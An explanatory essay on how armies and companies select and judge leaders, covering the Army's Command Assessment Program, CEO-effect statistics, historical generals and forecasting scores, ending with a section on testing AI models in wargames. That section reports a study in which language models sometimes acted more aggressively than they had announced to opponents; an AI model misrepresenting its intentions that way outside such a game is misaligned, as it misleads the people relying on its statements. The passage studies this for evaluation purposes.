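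Spain advised the task force and moderated one of the panels, so he writes as an insider. Still, the procedure he describes is careful and similar to structured interviews, which predict job performance better than most other selection methods. The first run cost $2.5 million, or about $3,300 per candidate, one-sixth of ghSMART's minimum fee for assessing an executive. That figure excludes people's time. The panels alone used 72 generals, more than a fifth of the Army's one- and two-star generals, and the 2023 season needed a staff of 482 soldiers.

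### How much strategic potential counted

At first, the Army's twelve four-star generals set the weights for the scores. Pilgrim (2023) explains in *Army Command Assessment Program ‘turning heads’ in fourth year of leadership selections* that the ranking formula added four scores from Fort Knox to the board's score for past performance. The Army gave the board's score the largest weight.

In 2023 the Army reversed the order of its process. An algorithm screened the personnel files and recommended whom to invite, and 18 officers it had passed over got in with a three-star general's endorsement. After the assessments, a new job performance panel rated the files of those who had passed. The weights became public in January 2025. This table combines the figures in Byerly's *The Command Assessment Program Decoded* (2025) with the breakdown of the leadership score that an Army spokeswoman gave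 Task & Purpose for *Army program that includes peer reviews ahead of command selection*.

| Score | Colonels and sergeants major | Lieutenant colonels |
|---|---|---|
| File, rated by the job performance panel | 50% | 40% |
| Written communication | 10% | 10% |
| Verbal communication | 10% | 15% |
| Leadership: panel interview | 5% | 5% |
| Leadership: peer and subordinate ratings | 5% | 5% |
| Strategic potential | 10% | 25% together with fitness |
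| Physical fitness | 10% | (see above) |

For a colonel, strategic potential and physical fitness each counted for 10 percent of the total score. Strategic potential's real influence was probably smaller, because a score's contribution to the variation in the total depends on the square of its weight. If a colonel's six scores (counting leadership as one) were equally spread out and unrelated to one another, the file would account for 83 percent of the variation in the total and strategic potential for about 3 percent. Overlap between the scores would change these figures, as would the card summarizing each candidate's results at Fort Knox, which the job performance panel saw when it rated the files in 2023.

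The contents of the strategic score are less clear than its weight. In the 2019 trial, the tests of readiness for command and strategic potential covered cognitive ability, creative thinking, writing, speaking and "strategic temperament". By 2025 writing and speaking were scored separately, so the strategic potential score was presumably based on the cognitive and personality tests. According to Task & Purpose's *Army will review selection boards that choose leaders for command*, these tests measured cognitive capacity, emotional intelligence, conscientiousness and self-awareness, among other traits.

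All of these may help a strategist, but strategic competence means coping with people who adapt, and nobody at Fort Knox was trying to defeat the candidates. The closest they came to facing opposition was on the obstacle course, where teammates might disagree about how to use the ladder. An officer could therefore earn a top score for strategic potential without having to revise a plan that an opponent had seen through.

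### How far the program changed the list

In the first full run, 436 officers won commands or other key posts. Spain reports that 150 of them, or 34 percent, would not have been chosen on their files alone. In a lottery among the 750 candidates, that share would have been about 42 percent. So although the file was the most heavily weighted factor, the final list differed from the board's ranking nearly as much as a random draw would have.

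The panels were more likely to reject officers with weaker files. *Why Some Army Colonels Won't Make the Cut for Command* (2020) reports that they judged 90 of the 750 candidates not ready for command, and Spain counts 25 among these whose files would have won them a post. If the files alone would have filled the same number of posts, the panels rejected about 6 percent of the officers with winning files and 21 percent of the others. The interviews were blind, so the panels cannot simply have copied the board. Perhaps superiors and subordinates had noticed the same faults in the officers with weak records.

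Under the same assumption, only 25 of the 150 officers who lost a post that their files would have earned lost it because a panel had found them unfit. The other 125 had passed, but other officers had higher total scores. Supporters' most common argument, that the program kept toxic officers out of command, therefore applies to about a sixth of the changes. The case for the rest depends on whether small differences in essays, fitness and test scores meant anything.

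### Whether the scores predicted anything

The Army appears never to have published a comparison of the scores with how the officers later performed in command. In 2020 Spain expected the Army to know within a few years which of the new commanders were successful. The Army had also recorded every vote, so it could have found out which panelists were the best judges. Commands normally last about two years, so the first group had time to complete theirs before the program ended.

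The U.S. Army's *Army Talent Assessment Strategy 2024* (2024) says that talent assessments measure the attributes a person brings to a job, not job performance or unit effectiveness, which it calls outcomes. Showing that the attributes lead to the outcomes requires data on both.

Officials also cited a survey taken two months after the exit surveys at Fort Knox, when the candidates had learned their results. In it, 97 percent wanted the program to continue, though 11 percent wanted major changes. This is better evidence than praise from people still waiting for their scores, but it doesn't show that the assessment was accurate. Colonel Bob O'Brien, the program's director, pointed out that about 75 percent of the officers who failed and tried again passed the next time, and he credited the detailed feedback they got. Many may well have improved, and an officer who is overweight one autumn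 can certainly meet the limit by the next. But random error in the panels' decisions would produce the same pattern. In the first run 88 percent of candidates passed, so if panels had failed people at random, those who tried again would have passed at roughly that rate without improving.

The program was large enough for a fair test. With 436 commanders from a single year, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as small as .13 between scores and later results. They would need an outcome that does not depend on a superior who knows the scores. *The Battalion Commander Effect* (Spain, Mukunda and Bates, 2021) found evidence that battalion commanders strongly influence whether their lieutenants stay in the Army, especially the most promising ones. Retention is in the personnel records and does not have to be rated, but it does not measure how well a battalion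 fights, so the researchers would also want anonymous surveys of the battalion and observers' ratings from a training center. They would then check whether the Fort Knox scores improved on a prediction from the files alone. Strategic potential would take longest to check, since most battalion commanders are years away from a post that calls for strategy.

While the program lasted, officers who failed the assessment did not get battalions, so the Army could not compare them with commanders who had passed. The program's cancellation removed this obstacle, known as range restriction. An officer whom a panel judged unfit in 2023 can now win a command from a board that ignores the earlier results. If the Army kept the scores, it could now make the comparison.

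### Officers who stayed away

Task & Purpose reported that 54 percent of the officers eligible for battalion command chose not to take part in 2024, up from an average of about 40 percent since 2019. Fletcher's *Army Cancels Command Assessment Program After 5 Years* instead gives 40 percent as the level in 2019, before the program spread through the Army. The difference matters for judging whether the program caused the increase. If 40 percent was the average since 2019, the figures show a jump in the program's fifth year but not how the rate changed before then.

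The Army surveyed officers who had opted out, and their main reasons were personal, such as being eligible to retire or not wanting to move their families. These reasons existed before 2024, so they do not explain the rise unless something made them stronger. Byerly, who went through the program in 2020, remembers officers who felt blindsided by a new standard after 16 years of following the old one, which might put some people off. It is not possible to tell these explanations apart from the published figures.

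When more officers decline to compete, for whatever reason, any selection method becomes less useful. Suppose 1,900 officers are eligible for 450 posts. If 40 percent decline, the Army chooses from 1,140, and if 54 percent decline, it chooses from 874. If those who decline are typical of the eligible officers, the advantage of those chosen over the average competitor is about a fifth smaller in the second case. A ranking with a validity of .25 in the larger pool would need a validity of about .31 in the smaller one to give the same advantage.

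### General Hamilton's candidate

General Charles Hamilton, the head of Army Materiel Command, intervened on behalf of an officer whom a panel had found unfit for battalion command. According to Kime, in *Army Secretary Formally Establishes Service’s Command Review Program*, he arranged a second evaluation, which she also failed, but her name still appeared on the list of officers eligible for command. The Army removed her immediately after Military.com reported on the case in March 2024. Army Secretary Christine Wormuth relieved Hamilton that December after an investigation found that he had tried to use his authority to get a subordinate selected.

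An Army spokeswoman said the process had withstood the interference. Kuzminski, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, argues in her op-ed *Defending the Army's Command Assessment Program* that the case proves the safeguards worked. She notes that the colonel in charge recorded the episode in a formal memo. Critics, including some generals who spoke to Military.com, took the case as proof that the program was open to favoritism.

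Both sides have a point, but about different stages of the process. The assessors twice rejected a candidate backed by a four-star general, as a blind panel should be able to do. The failure came afterward, when somebody put her on the list anyway, and she stayed there until reporters wrote about it. Requiring a written reason for every departure from the panel's verdict might have prevented this, while better interviews would not have.

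### Permanent in January, canceled by summer

On 16 January 2025, days before the end of the Biden administration, the Army published Wormuth's directive making the program permanent. Only officers certified by the program could hold the commands it covered, and the secretary would approve the weights. The Army also promised to publish selection rates every year and to review the program's effects on retention and demographic trends (U.S. Army, *Army publishes directive establishing the Command Assessment Program*, 2025). None of these measures required the Army to check the scores against performance in command.

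Wormuth's successor, Dan Driscoll, withdrew the program's permanent status a few months later. His spokesman said a review would examine whether the program tested for attributes that promote "lethality" and "meritocracy". The Army briefly planned to rename the program the Army Warrior Leader Certification. Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders* reported that the Army then canceled it and went back to boards that review candidates' files. A spokesman said earlier assessment results would not be considered.

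Officials explained the decision only by saying it was in line with a Pentagon memo of 20 June. The memo demanded "fair, transparent, colorblind, and merit-based processes" (Leitner et al., 2025, *Evaluating Military Officer Promotion and Selection Procedures*) and told the services to review their procedures. A defense official said the Pentagon was still reviewing them when the Army canceled the program. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote "Good riddance" (Fox News, *Hegseth details Trump admin’s cartel crackdown, strike on drug boat in Caribbean*) and added that promotions would depend only on merit and performance.

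The charge that the program was a diversity scheme has some basis in its early language. Spain wrote that McConville wanted inclusiveness at the core of the work, and the Army picked panelists partly for their sex and ethnicity. But the panels could not see the candidates. Kuzminski points out that the program began under the first Trump administration, and that the Army could have changed its criteria to suit the second. A former officer who had been through three of the assessments objected that the comments the old boards relied on came to "the equivalent of two tweets" across five evaluations, since by his calculation they average 18 words per evaluation.

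The Army had not shown that the program worked, but it also gave no evidence that choosing commanders from their files worked better. The burden of proof should fall on both methods.

### A wargame for would-be generals

As of late 2026, boards that read officers' files again choose the Army's battalion and brigade commanders. The next attempt to test officers directly is one level higher, in the Joint Warfighter Evaluation that Hegseth announced in September 2026 for colonels and Navy captains competing for their first star. Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) describes the formats, based on internal plans that Fox News obtained and the Pentagon had not confirmed.

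| Service | Officers | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Army | about 900 | Remote written assessment, then a digital wargame |
| Air Force | about 1,330 | Two-hour online analysis, then a one-hour interactive simulation |
| Navy | about 308 | Three-hour written test, then a wargame of two to three hours at the Naval War College |
| Marine Corps | up to 175 | Eight-hour remote evaluation with written and situational-judgment tests |
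| Space Force | about 125 | Similar to the Air Force |

In some versions an AI-driven adversary responds to the officer's moves, and the Navy's captains will face an opposing force while evaluators watch. This tests something closer to strategic competence than anything at Fort Knox does. But the test is much shorter, and a single wargame gives a noisy score. Officers who take it remotely might get help unless someone supervises them.

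The first assessments are due between February and June 2027, before promotion boards that meet from July to September. Stuart Scheller, the Pentagon adviser in charge, says performance reports will remain the "bedrock" of promotion. The Pentagon has not decided how much the new scores will count and plans to study the first cycle before settling their future influence. A few months of data can show whether the scores agree with officers' files, but not whether they identify better generals. That would take years to test, and the test would be cleanest if the 2027 boards never saw the scores.

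## Judging commanders and leaders by their record

The Pentagon intends to keep choosing generals mainly by their performance reports even after its new wargame begins. Companies and voters also judge leaders mostly by past results. Unlike an exercise, a record covers years of real work. But the unit, company or country the leader took over deserves part of the credit.

### Two bosses and a cap

Two superiors evaluate a US Army officer, normally once a year. The rater, usually the officer's immediate boss, describes the officer's work. The senior rater, usually the boss's boss, compares the officer with others of the same rank and may give the top mark to fewer than half of them. Without this cap, most superiors would give nearly everyone the top mark to avoid quarrels. A board member can read a row of marks at a glance but has little time to ask how the officer earned them.

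The cap makes the top mark more informative, but also makes it depend on who else is in the group. Suppose a general rates seven lieutenant colonels, judges them perfectly, and can give three of them the top mark. An officer who is better than 70 percent of the Army's lieutenant colonels will miss the top mark about one time in four, because at least three of the other six are better. An exactly average officer will get it about one time in three. This luck partly evens out over several postings. The cap also gives the general a reason to save his top marks for officers who are about to face a board, so a mark may depend on the board's timing as well as the officer's ability.

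### Abler officers, fewer early promotions

Boards that read these files seem to favor the less intelligent of two otherwise similar officers, according to *Intellectual Capital* (Spain, Mohundro and Banks, 2015). The finding comes from Spain's doctoral research on 13 years of West Point graduates, which he had expected to show the opposite. Officers whose cognitive ability was one standard deviation higher had 29 percent lower odds of early promotion to major, 18 percent lower odds of early promotion to lieutenant colonel, and 32 percent lower odds of selection for battalion command. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 32 percent lower odds would reduce a 25 percent chance of selection to about 18 percent.

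Spain and colleagues compared officers of the same sex, ethnicity, branch and time deployed, and also adjusted for their academic grades and physical scores at West Point. Adjusting for grades complicates the result because, if two cadets have the same grades, the one with more ability probably worked less. Some of the apparent penalty for ability could therefore be a penalty for low effort. To check this, they divided officers into three groups by their cadet military grades, which they treat as a sign of motivation, and found the penalty in every group. This helps, but a cadet who is motivated in military training may still put little effort into academic subjects.

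The boards had no direct information about ability, so whatever held more able officers back must have shown up in their files. Spain and colleagues offer four explanations. Able officers may spend more time at graduate school and in unusual posts, and therefore get fewer reports from tactical units. Their superiors may mistake their questions for disloyalty. They may sense that the Army undervalues ideas and stop trying as hard. Or they may be worse junior officers than their peers. A commander of a special operations selection team told the researchers that his unit avoided candidates with high scores on its intelligence test because "they take too long to make a decision."

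The Army could test the graduate-school explanation by comparing officers who have the same number of reports from tactical units. If more able officers really are worse at junior jobs, the boards may be choosing the right battalion commanders while shrinking the supply of future strategists. Spain and colleagues consider it almost inconceivable that ability would not help generals, but they offer no data on generals.

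In the same research, cadets' military grades, based mainly on 11 job ratings over four years, predicted all three kinds of success very well. An officer whom superiors rate highly at 20 seems likely to impress other superiors at 35. But the grades and the later selections both rest on superiors' opinions, so their agreement does not show that the superiors are right about who fights well.

### Dismissal in wartime

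In a war, superiors see how a general does against a real enemy and can dismiss him within days. Berlin (1989), in *U.S. Army World War II Corps Commanders*, studied the 34 generals who led American corps, formations of several divisions, in combat. Their class rankings at West Point would not have identified them, since seven of the 23 who graduated there finished in the top third of their class and seven in the bottom third. The Army had mostly chosen them for their success in commanding divisions. From June 1944 it also withheld the promotions that came with high command until a general had proved himself in battle.

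Seven of the 34 commanders lost their corps, two of them purely for medical reasons. The other five had disappointed a superior, usually by not advancing aggressively enough, though health also played a part in two of those five cases. Lloyd Fredendall's dismissal after the defeat at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia is the easiest to defend, because both his subordinates and his superiors thought he should go.

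The other four cases involved two army commanders. Mark Clark removed Ernest Dawley and John Lucas in Italy, and Courtney Hodges was dissatisfied with Charles Corlett and John Millikin, who served under him. Four cases are too few to show that Clark and Hodges were harsher than other army commanders, but a corps commander's record evidently depended partly on who his superior was.

Dawley, Lucas and Lucian Truscott commanded the same corps in turn, all under Clark. Dawley lost the command in September 1943, after the landing at Salerno, and Lucas lost it five months later at Anzio. Truscott then did well enough to be given command of an army. These results are a weak basis for ranking the three. Dawley and Lucas were each defending a new beachhead against German attack when Clark lost confidence in them, while Truscott had about three months to build up his forces before breaking out of Anzio.

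Similar failures also had very different effects on careers. Dawley returned to the rank of colonel, while the Army promoted Fredendall to lieutenant general because the promotion was already under way when he lost his corps. Hodges dismissed Millikin during the fighting for the Rhine bridge at Remagen and gave him an unsatisfactory rating. Millikin, whom Patton had rated highly, formally objected that the successful outcome had justified his decisions. General Bradley, their superior, wrote that Millikin's replacement, Van Fleet, was better qualified, but that the dismissal should not count against Millikin's record. A later board reviewing Millikin's file would have found differing opinions of him from three senior generals.

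### Dividing up the credit

Judging the three commanders fairly requires knowing how much results usually change when only the commander changes. The Second World War offers too few cases to measure this, but management researchers can study thousands of companies and chief executives. Since the 1970s, they have used variance decomposition to estimate how much of the variation in company performance is associated with the year, the industry, the company and its chief executive.

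Here are three invented companies in the same industry. Each has two chief executives, who serve two years each. The figures are return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of what the company owns.

| Company | Chief executive | Return in each year | Executive's average | Company's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | 9, 11 | 10 | 8 |
| A | Ben | 5, 7 | 6 | 8 |
| B | Carla | 5, 7 | 6 | 6 |
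| B | Dev | 5, 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C | Eva | 2, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | Finn | 4, 6 | 5 | 4 |

The average of all 12 returns is 6. Squaring each return's distance from 6 and adding the squares gives the total variation, 64. Replacing each return with its company's average gives a sum of 32, so differences between companies account for half of the total. Using each executive's average instead gives 52, so the executives account for another 20, or 31 percent. The remaining 12, or 19 percent, is variation from year to year under the same executive.

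The share of the variation in company results attributed to executives depends on when the researcher adds them to the analysis. If a strong company hires strong executives, either could explain its good results, and the analysis credits whichever the researcher adds first. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) found that chief executives accounted for 18.0 percent of the variation when added last, as is usual, and 52.8 percent when added first.

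### How much of the executives' share is luck

Executives would seem to account for some of the variation in returns even if returns were random, because two averages of random numbers are rarely equal. Twelve returns have 11 independent differences from their common average. Grouping them by company accounts for two of these, and grouping them by executive accounts for three more. If returns were random, executives would therefore account for 3/11 of the variation on average, or 27 percent, which makes the 31 percent in the table less impressive.

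Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, analyzed the returns of American companies from 1993 to 2012. The analysis attributed 17.7 percent of the variation to chief executives. When Fitza replaced only the returns with random numbers and repeated the analysis 100 times, the executives' average share was 13.3 percent. Fitza concluded that an executive effect of only 3.9 to 5.0 percent of the variation could clearly be distinguished from chance.

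Quigley and Graffin rebuilt the data, left out executives who had served only one year, and found that grouping by executive appeared to explain 11.0 percent of the variation in random numbers. The counting rule predicts this figure, since the sample had 2,228 more executives than companies, which is 11.0 percent of its 20,347 independent differences. But subtracting 11.0 points from the real result removes too much, because the random numbers were all noise, while the year, industry, company and executive left only 44 percent of the variation in the real data unexplained. If that 44 percent is noise, grouping by executive would pick up about 6 percentage points by chance, leaving about 12 of the original 18. Quigley and Graffin's own adjustment, which works slightly differently, left 13.

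Quigley and Graffin then used multilevel modeling, which estimates how widely executives differ as a group instead of fitting a separate average to each one. This method attributed 21.8 percent of the variation in the real data to chief executives, compared with 0.1 percent in the random data. They have the better argument on the narrow question of whether Fitza's subtraction was correct.

Quigley and Graffin conceded that real luck can last for years, while Fitza's random numbers changed every year, so that much of the luck evened out within an executive's tenure. Their examples are an executive who launches a product that a predecessor developed, and Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that with more realistic assumptions about luck, the effect of chief executives is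 almost indistinguishable from chance under either method.

Quigley and Graffin expected lasting luck to cancel out over many executives, since it hides some good performances and inflates others. Luck does cancel out in the average, but their method measures the spread around the average, which independent luck always widens. If executives' skill and lasting luck each have a standard deviation of two points, their combined results have a standard deviation of 2.8. Luck would leave the spread unchanged only if it tended to hurt the best executives and help the worst.

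How much a company board should read into an executive's record depends on which side of the dispute is right. If the board knows what an average executive would have achieved at the same company, Quigley and Graffin's estimates give a five-year average a reliability of about .68, so most of the difference between two executives' averages would be real. Under the same assumption, the reliability is only about .12 if executives account for 4 percent of the variation and the rest of their apparent share is luck that lasts for their whole tenure, though the average would look just as steady.

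### When leaders die in office

Ordinary changes of leader are poor evidence of how much a leader affects results, because the results often cause the change. If a board fires its chief executive after two terrible years, profits will probably recover a little under almost anyone, since terrible years are usually partly bad luck. The successor then gets credit for the recovery. A chief executive's death in a car accident is better evidence because it is much less likely to depend on how the company is doing.

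*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) examines 449 chief executives of American public companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn under its next leader. After a sudden death, the price fell by an average of about 1 percent over four days, which could be chance. But in a tenth of cases it fell by at least 13 percent, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 percent. Investors evidently thought that some companies had lost an excellent leader and that others were better off without theirs.

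Prices fell by an average of 3.4 percent when the executive was under 59 and rose by 4.4 percent when the executive was over 65. Among founders, they fell by 5.9 percent when the founder was young and rose by 7.0 percent when the founder was old. But age, tenure, company size and other recorded characteristics together explained only a small part of the differences in price changes, so a board that relied on them would miss most of what investors seemed to know.

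Companies' later results were mostly consistent with investors' reactions. Profitability tended to fall at companies whose share prices had reacted worst and to rise at those whose prices had reacted best. Over three years, the third of companies with the worst reactions went bankrupt, left the stock exchange or closed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while the third with the best reactions did so 5.7 points less often. Each third contains only about 50 companies, so 8.5 points is about four companies.

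Comparing performance before and after a leader's death measures the difference between that leader and the successor, including the disruption of the handover, but not how good either leader was. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied Danish chief executives who remained in charge but had less time for work because they went to the hospital. Profitability and investment fell, and financial distress became more likely. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers were hospitalized.

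Leaders' deaths are rare, so Koren, Orbán and colleagues (2025), in *CEOs and firm performance*, compared ordinary changes of leader with fake ones. They had records of every Hungarian firm from 1992 to 2022. In firms that kept the same chief executive, they chose random dates and pretended that a new one had taken over. If firms that appear to get a better chief executive improve by 7 percent, for example, but firms with fake changes that look equally good improve by 4 percent, only 3 percentage points can be due to the new leader. In the actual data, a better executive raised performance by 3 percent and a worse one lowered it by 2 percent. These effects are much smaller than the differences between the raw records of most firms.

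The same reasoning could help with generals. The two corps commanders who left for purely medical reasons, Gilbert Cook and Manton Eddy, are better evidence about the effect of changing a commander than the five whose superiors had lost confidence in them. A historian could compare units' performance before and after the loss of every commander who fell ill, crashed or died from a chance shell. Wounds are less useful as evidence, because reckless commanders are wounded more often.

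### Presidents and dictators

National leaders pose the same problem, because the economy affects who stays in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win reelection during a recession. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) therefore studied leaders who died in office, using data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Kellogg Insight's article about the study, also titled *Do Leaders Matter?*, reports that 65 of the leaders died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents.

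Jones and Olken asked whether economic growth changed more around these leaders' deaths than it normally does. They did not assume which way growth would move, since a death can remove a good leader or a bad one. They found larger changes than normal, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints on their power.

Evidence that leaders matter does not show which leaders were good. If a country's growth jumps after its dictator dies, the dictator may have been terrible, the successor may be excellent, or the harvest may have been good. Data from seventy-seven such deaths can show that growth changes more than usual afterward, but the change after any one death could be a coincidence.

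Easterly and Pennings (2025), in *Leader value added*, tried to estimate individual leaders' contributions with a method education researchers use to estimate how much each teacher adds to pupils' progress. They compare each leader with others from the same country, then reduce noisier estimates by more. Suppose a country's economy grows 3 percentage points a year faster than usual over four years under one leader. If luck moves yearly growth by about 5 points, the four-year average is uncertain by 2.5 points. If leaders typically differ by only 1 point, the best estimate of this leader's contribution is about 0.4 points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 2.2, so the fast growth is weak evidence of a good leader.

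In an earlier version of the paper, Easterly and Pennings found that few leaders made statistically significant contributions to growth, and that many of those who did were surprises. They called average growth during a leader's time in office "largely useless" for measuring the leader's contribution. Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have made a significant contribution, which seems to conflict with Jones and Olken's result. Both findings could be right if autocrats have larger effects on growth but also govern countries where growth is more erratic. It would then be easier to show that autocrats as a group affect growth than to identify a good autocrat.

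### Ranking the generals of the past

Several people have tried to rank historical generals statistically from their long records. In 2017 Ethan Arsht published a widely read ranking based on a baseball statistic called wins above replacement, which is how many more games a team wins with a player than with an ordinary substitute. Arsht collected data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia. A model estimated each side's chance of winning, mainly from the size of the two armies. A general with a 60 percent chance gained 0.4 points for a win and lost 0.6 for a defeat, and Arsht added up each general's points.

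Napoleon ranked first, with about 16.7 points to about 7.4 for Julius Caesar. He won 38 of the 43 battles listed for him, and the score implies that a substitute would have won about 21 of them. Robert E. Lee's score was negative.

Luck cannot explain Napoleon's position. He won 38 of his 43 listed battles, and if every battle were a coin flip, a general would do that well about once in eight million tries. But most of the ranking is noise, because the average general in the data fought only 1.5 battles, too few to rule out a lucky streak. The ranking also adds up points instead of averaging them, which rewards long careers. Alexander the Great won all nine of his listed battles, but he could score only 4.5 if a substitute would have won half of them.

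Napoleon's lead is still hard to interpret. The model adjusts for the number of troops but not their quality, and for much of his career his soldiers were more experienced and better organized than their opponents, which probably makes his score too high. But one of his great skills was bringing more men to the battlefield than the enemy expected, and adjusting for numbers removes that skill from his score. The score doesn't show which error is larger.

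Generals also choose when to fight. In 1813 the powers allied against Napoleon agreed to avoid battle with him in person and attack his marshals instead. Their plan reflected his skill, but it also means the data lack some battles he would otherwise have fought.

The ranking also does little to measure strategy. In February 1814 Napoleon won four battles in six days against armies invading France, and each victory would add to his total, but he gave up his throne in April. In 1812 he had taken Moscow after a battle that most lists count as a French victory, and then lost most of his army on the retreat. A list that scored campaigns by whether they achieved their political purpose would rank him lower, though it would have far fewer cases.

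A better test of the method would be whether a general's score from the first half of a long career predicts his score from the second half. If it did, the score would measure something stable about the general, or at least about his army. Only a few dozen generals have fought enough battles for this test.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments solve the problem of small numbers by scoring a leader's judgment on many questions instead of the leader's results. Competitors estimate the probability of near-term events, such as a government falling by the end of the year, and the organizers score those estimates against what happened.

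The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Over *N* questions, with forecasts *f* and outcomes *o*, the score is the average

(1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Brier's original version also counts the error in the probability of "no", which doubles every score. In the following example, two officers answer five questions about a rival country.

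| Will the rival... | Outcome | Adams | Baker | Adams's squared error | Baker's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| move a division to the border by June? | yes | 70% | 95% | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |
| test a missile in July? | no | 20% | 5% | 0.0400 | 0.0025 |
| call up reservists by August? | no | 30% | 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| replace its defense minister this year? | yes | 60% | 20% | 0.1600 | 0.6400 |
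| close its airspace this year? | no | 10% | 5% | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | | 0.078 | 0.132 |

Baker was closer on four of the five questions, but his score is worse because he was confident and wrong about the minister. A board that remembered only his correct answers would prefer him.

The score also rewards honesty. An officer who believes an event has a 70 percent chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she says 90 percent to sound decisive, she can expect a worse score, 0.25, though sounding decisive may well help her in an interview or an evaluation report.

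From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with nearly 500 questions on world affairs. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70 percent of the volunteers in the top 2 percent one year stayed there the next. If the results had been pure luck, only about 2 percent would have. The project may have caused some of this consistency by putting its best forecasters together in teams, where they could help one another.

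The forecasting tournament's results are much stronger evidence of a stable skill than armies have for their generals. They also qualify Tetlock's earlier, discouraging finding about experts' long-term political forecasts. The tournament's questions mostly resolved within about a year, and forecasters could revise their answers as news came in. Tournaments also give everyone the same questions, though several questions about one crisis, like several decisions in one battle, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

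Unlike forecasters, however, commanders have to act, and their actions change the odds. Suppose an officer estimates a 70 percent chance that the enemy will attack through a mountain pass. Her commander mines the pass, and the enemy stays away. Her forecast scores 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by guessing 50 percent, although it may have been correct when she made it and may have helped prevent the attack. The volunteers in IARPA's tournament seldom faced this problem, because governments did not consult them before acting.

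Nobody in a forecasting tournament is trying to make the forecasters wrong, whereas an enemy who learned that a commander expected an attack through a mountain pass could attack somewhere else. Tournament organizers also write the questions, while a strategist has to notice which ones matter. A forecaster's ability to estimate the probability of a surprise attack doesn't help if nobody thinks to ask about one.

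Free-play exercises could bring some of this back. Before each battle, the commander would write down the probability of specific enemy responses to his plan, such as committing the reserve by noon or abandoning a town. Controllers could score these forecasts that evening. Twenty forecasts in each of five exercises would give him a record of 100 predictions about opponents who were reacting to him. He might still fight in ways that made some forecasts come true, so someone outside his chain of command would have to choose the questions.

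## Which of these practices can be adapted to test AI systems

A human commander in a free-play exercise could write down, before each move, what they expect the enemy to do next, and three AI models have already done this. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. All three are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. Every turn, each model predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention, and chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

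Testers can restart an AI model in the middle of a simulated battle, give it a different army, or have it fight a copy of itself, which an army can't do with a colonel. But the model's training data may include accounts of the battle, and its developer may replace the model a month later.

### A standing human opponent

The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment wins partly because it fights all year while its opponents come and go. The equivalent for AI would be a team of people who have to qualify, play against models full time, and can read the records of earlier games. Someone who plays against a model once does not know its habits, but a wartime enemy would have studied them.

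Payne's records show how much such a team could learn. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when it chose actions low on the game's escalation ladder, but at the middle levels it went further than announced in 70 percent of cases. The other models had a memory of Claude's past moves but did not adjust to them. A human team with a day to read the log probably would have. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models, mostly because it held back, but won six of its eight games with a deadline. A team that had practiced against it only in open-ended games would have thought it harmless, so a standing team has to vary the conditions.

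These numbers are small, and if the conditions made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about 6 percent of the time. Payne also points out that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have changed GPT-5.2's play.

A standing human team would get better at beating models, which would make later models look weaker than they are. Testers can check for this by also playing new models against a few old ones, which stay at the same strength as long as nobody alters them. Testers would then use the human team to find weaknesses and the old models to measure whether new ones had improved.

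No published experiment appears to have kept a standing human team to play against a model. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes something close to the reverse, a one-day wargame in November 2025 in which an AI system supplied the enemy's reactions and groups of officers checked them. The college was training the officers, but a record of how often they rejected the system's moves, and why, would also have helped assess the system.

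### Open moves and independent umpires

In most crisis games for AI, the players choose actions from a list, so the games are not free play. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), language models and national security experts played the same wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, and the models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. How aggressive the simulated players were depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's actions. In the written discussions, the players hardly responded to one another. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes longer games, with several rounds of decisions, in which models received the same briefings and options as people in training exercises.

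Comparing a model's decisions with those of human experts measures how closely the model resembles them. If the experts order a blockade and the model does not, the comparison can't show which choice was better unless an opponent responds and someone rules on the result.

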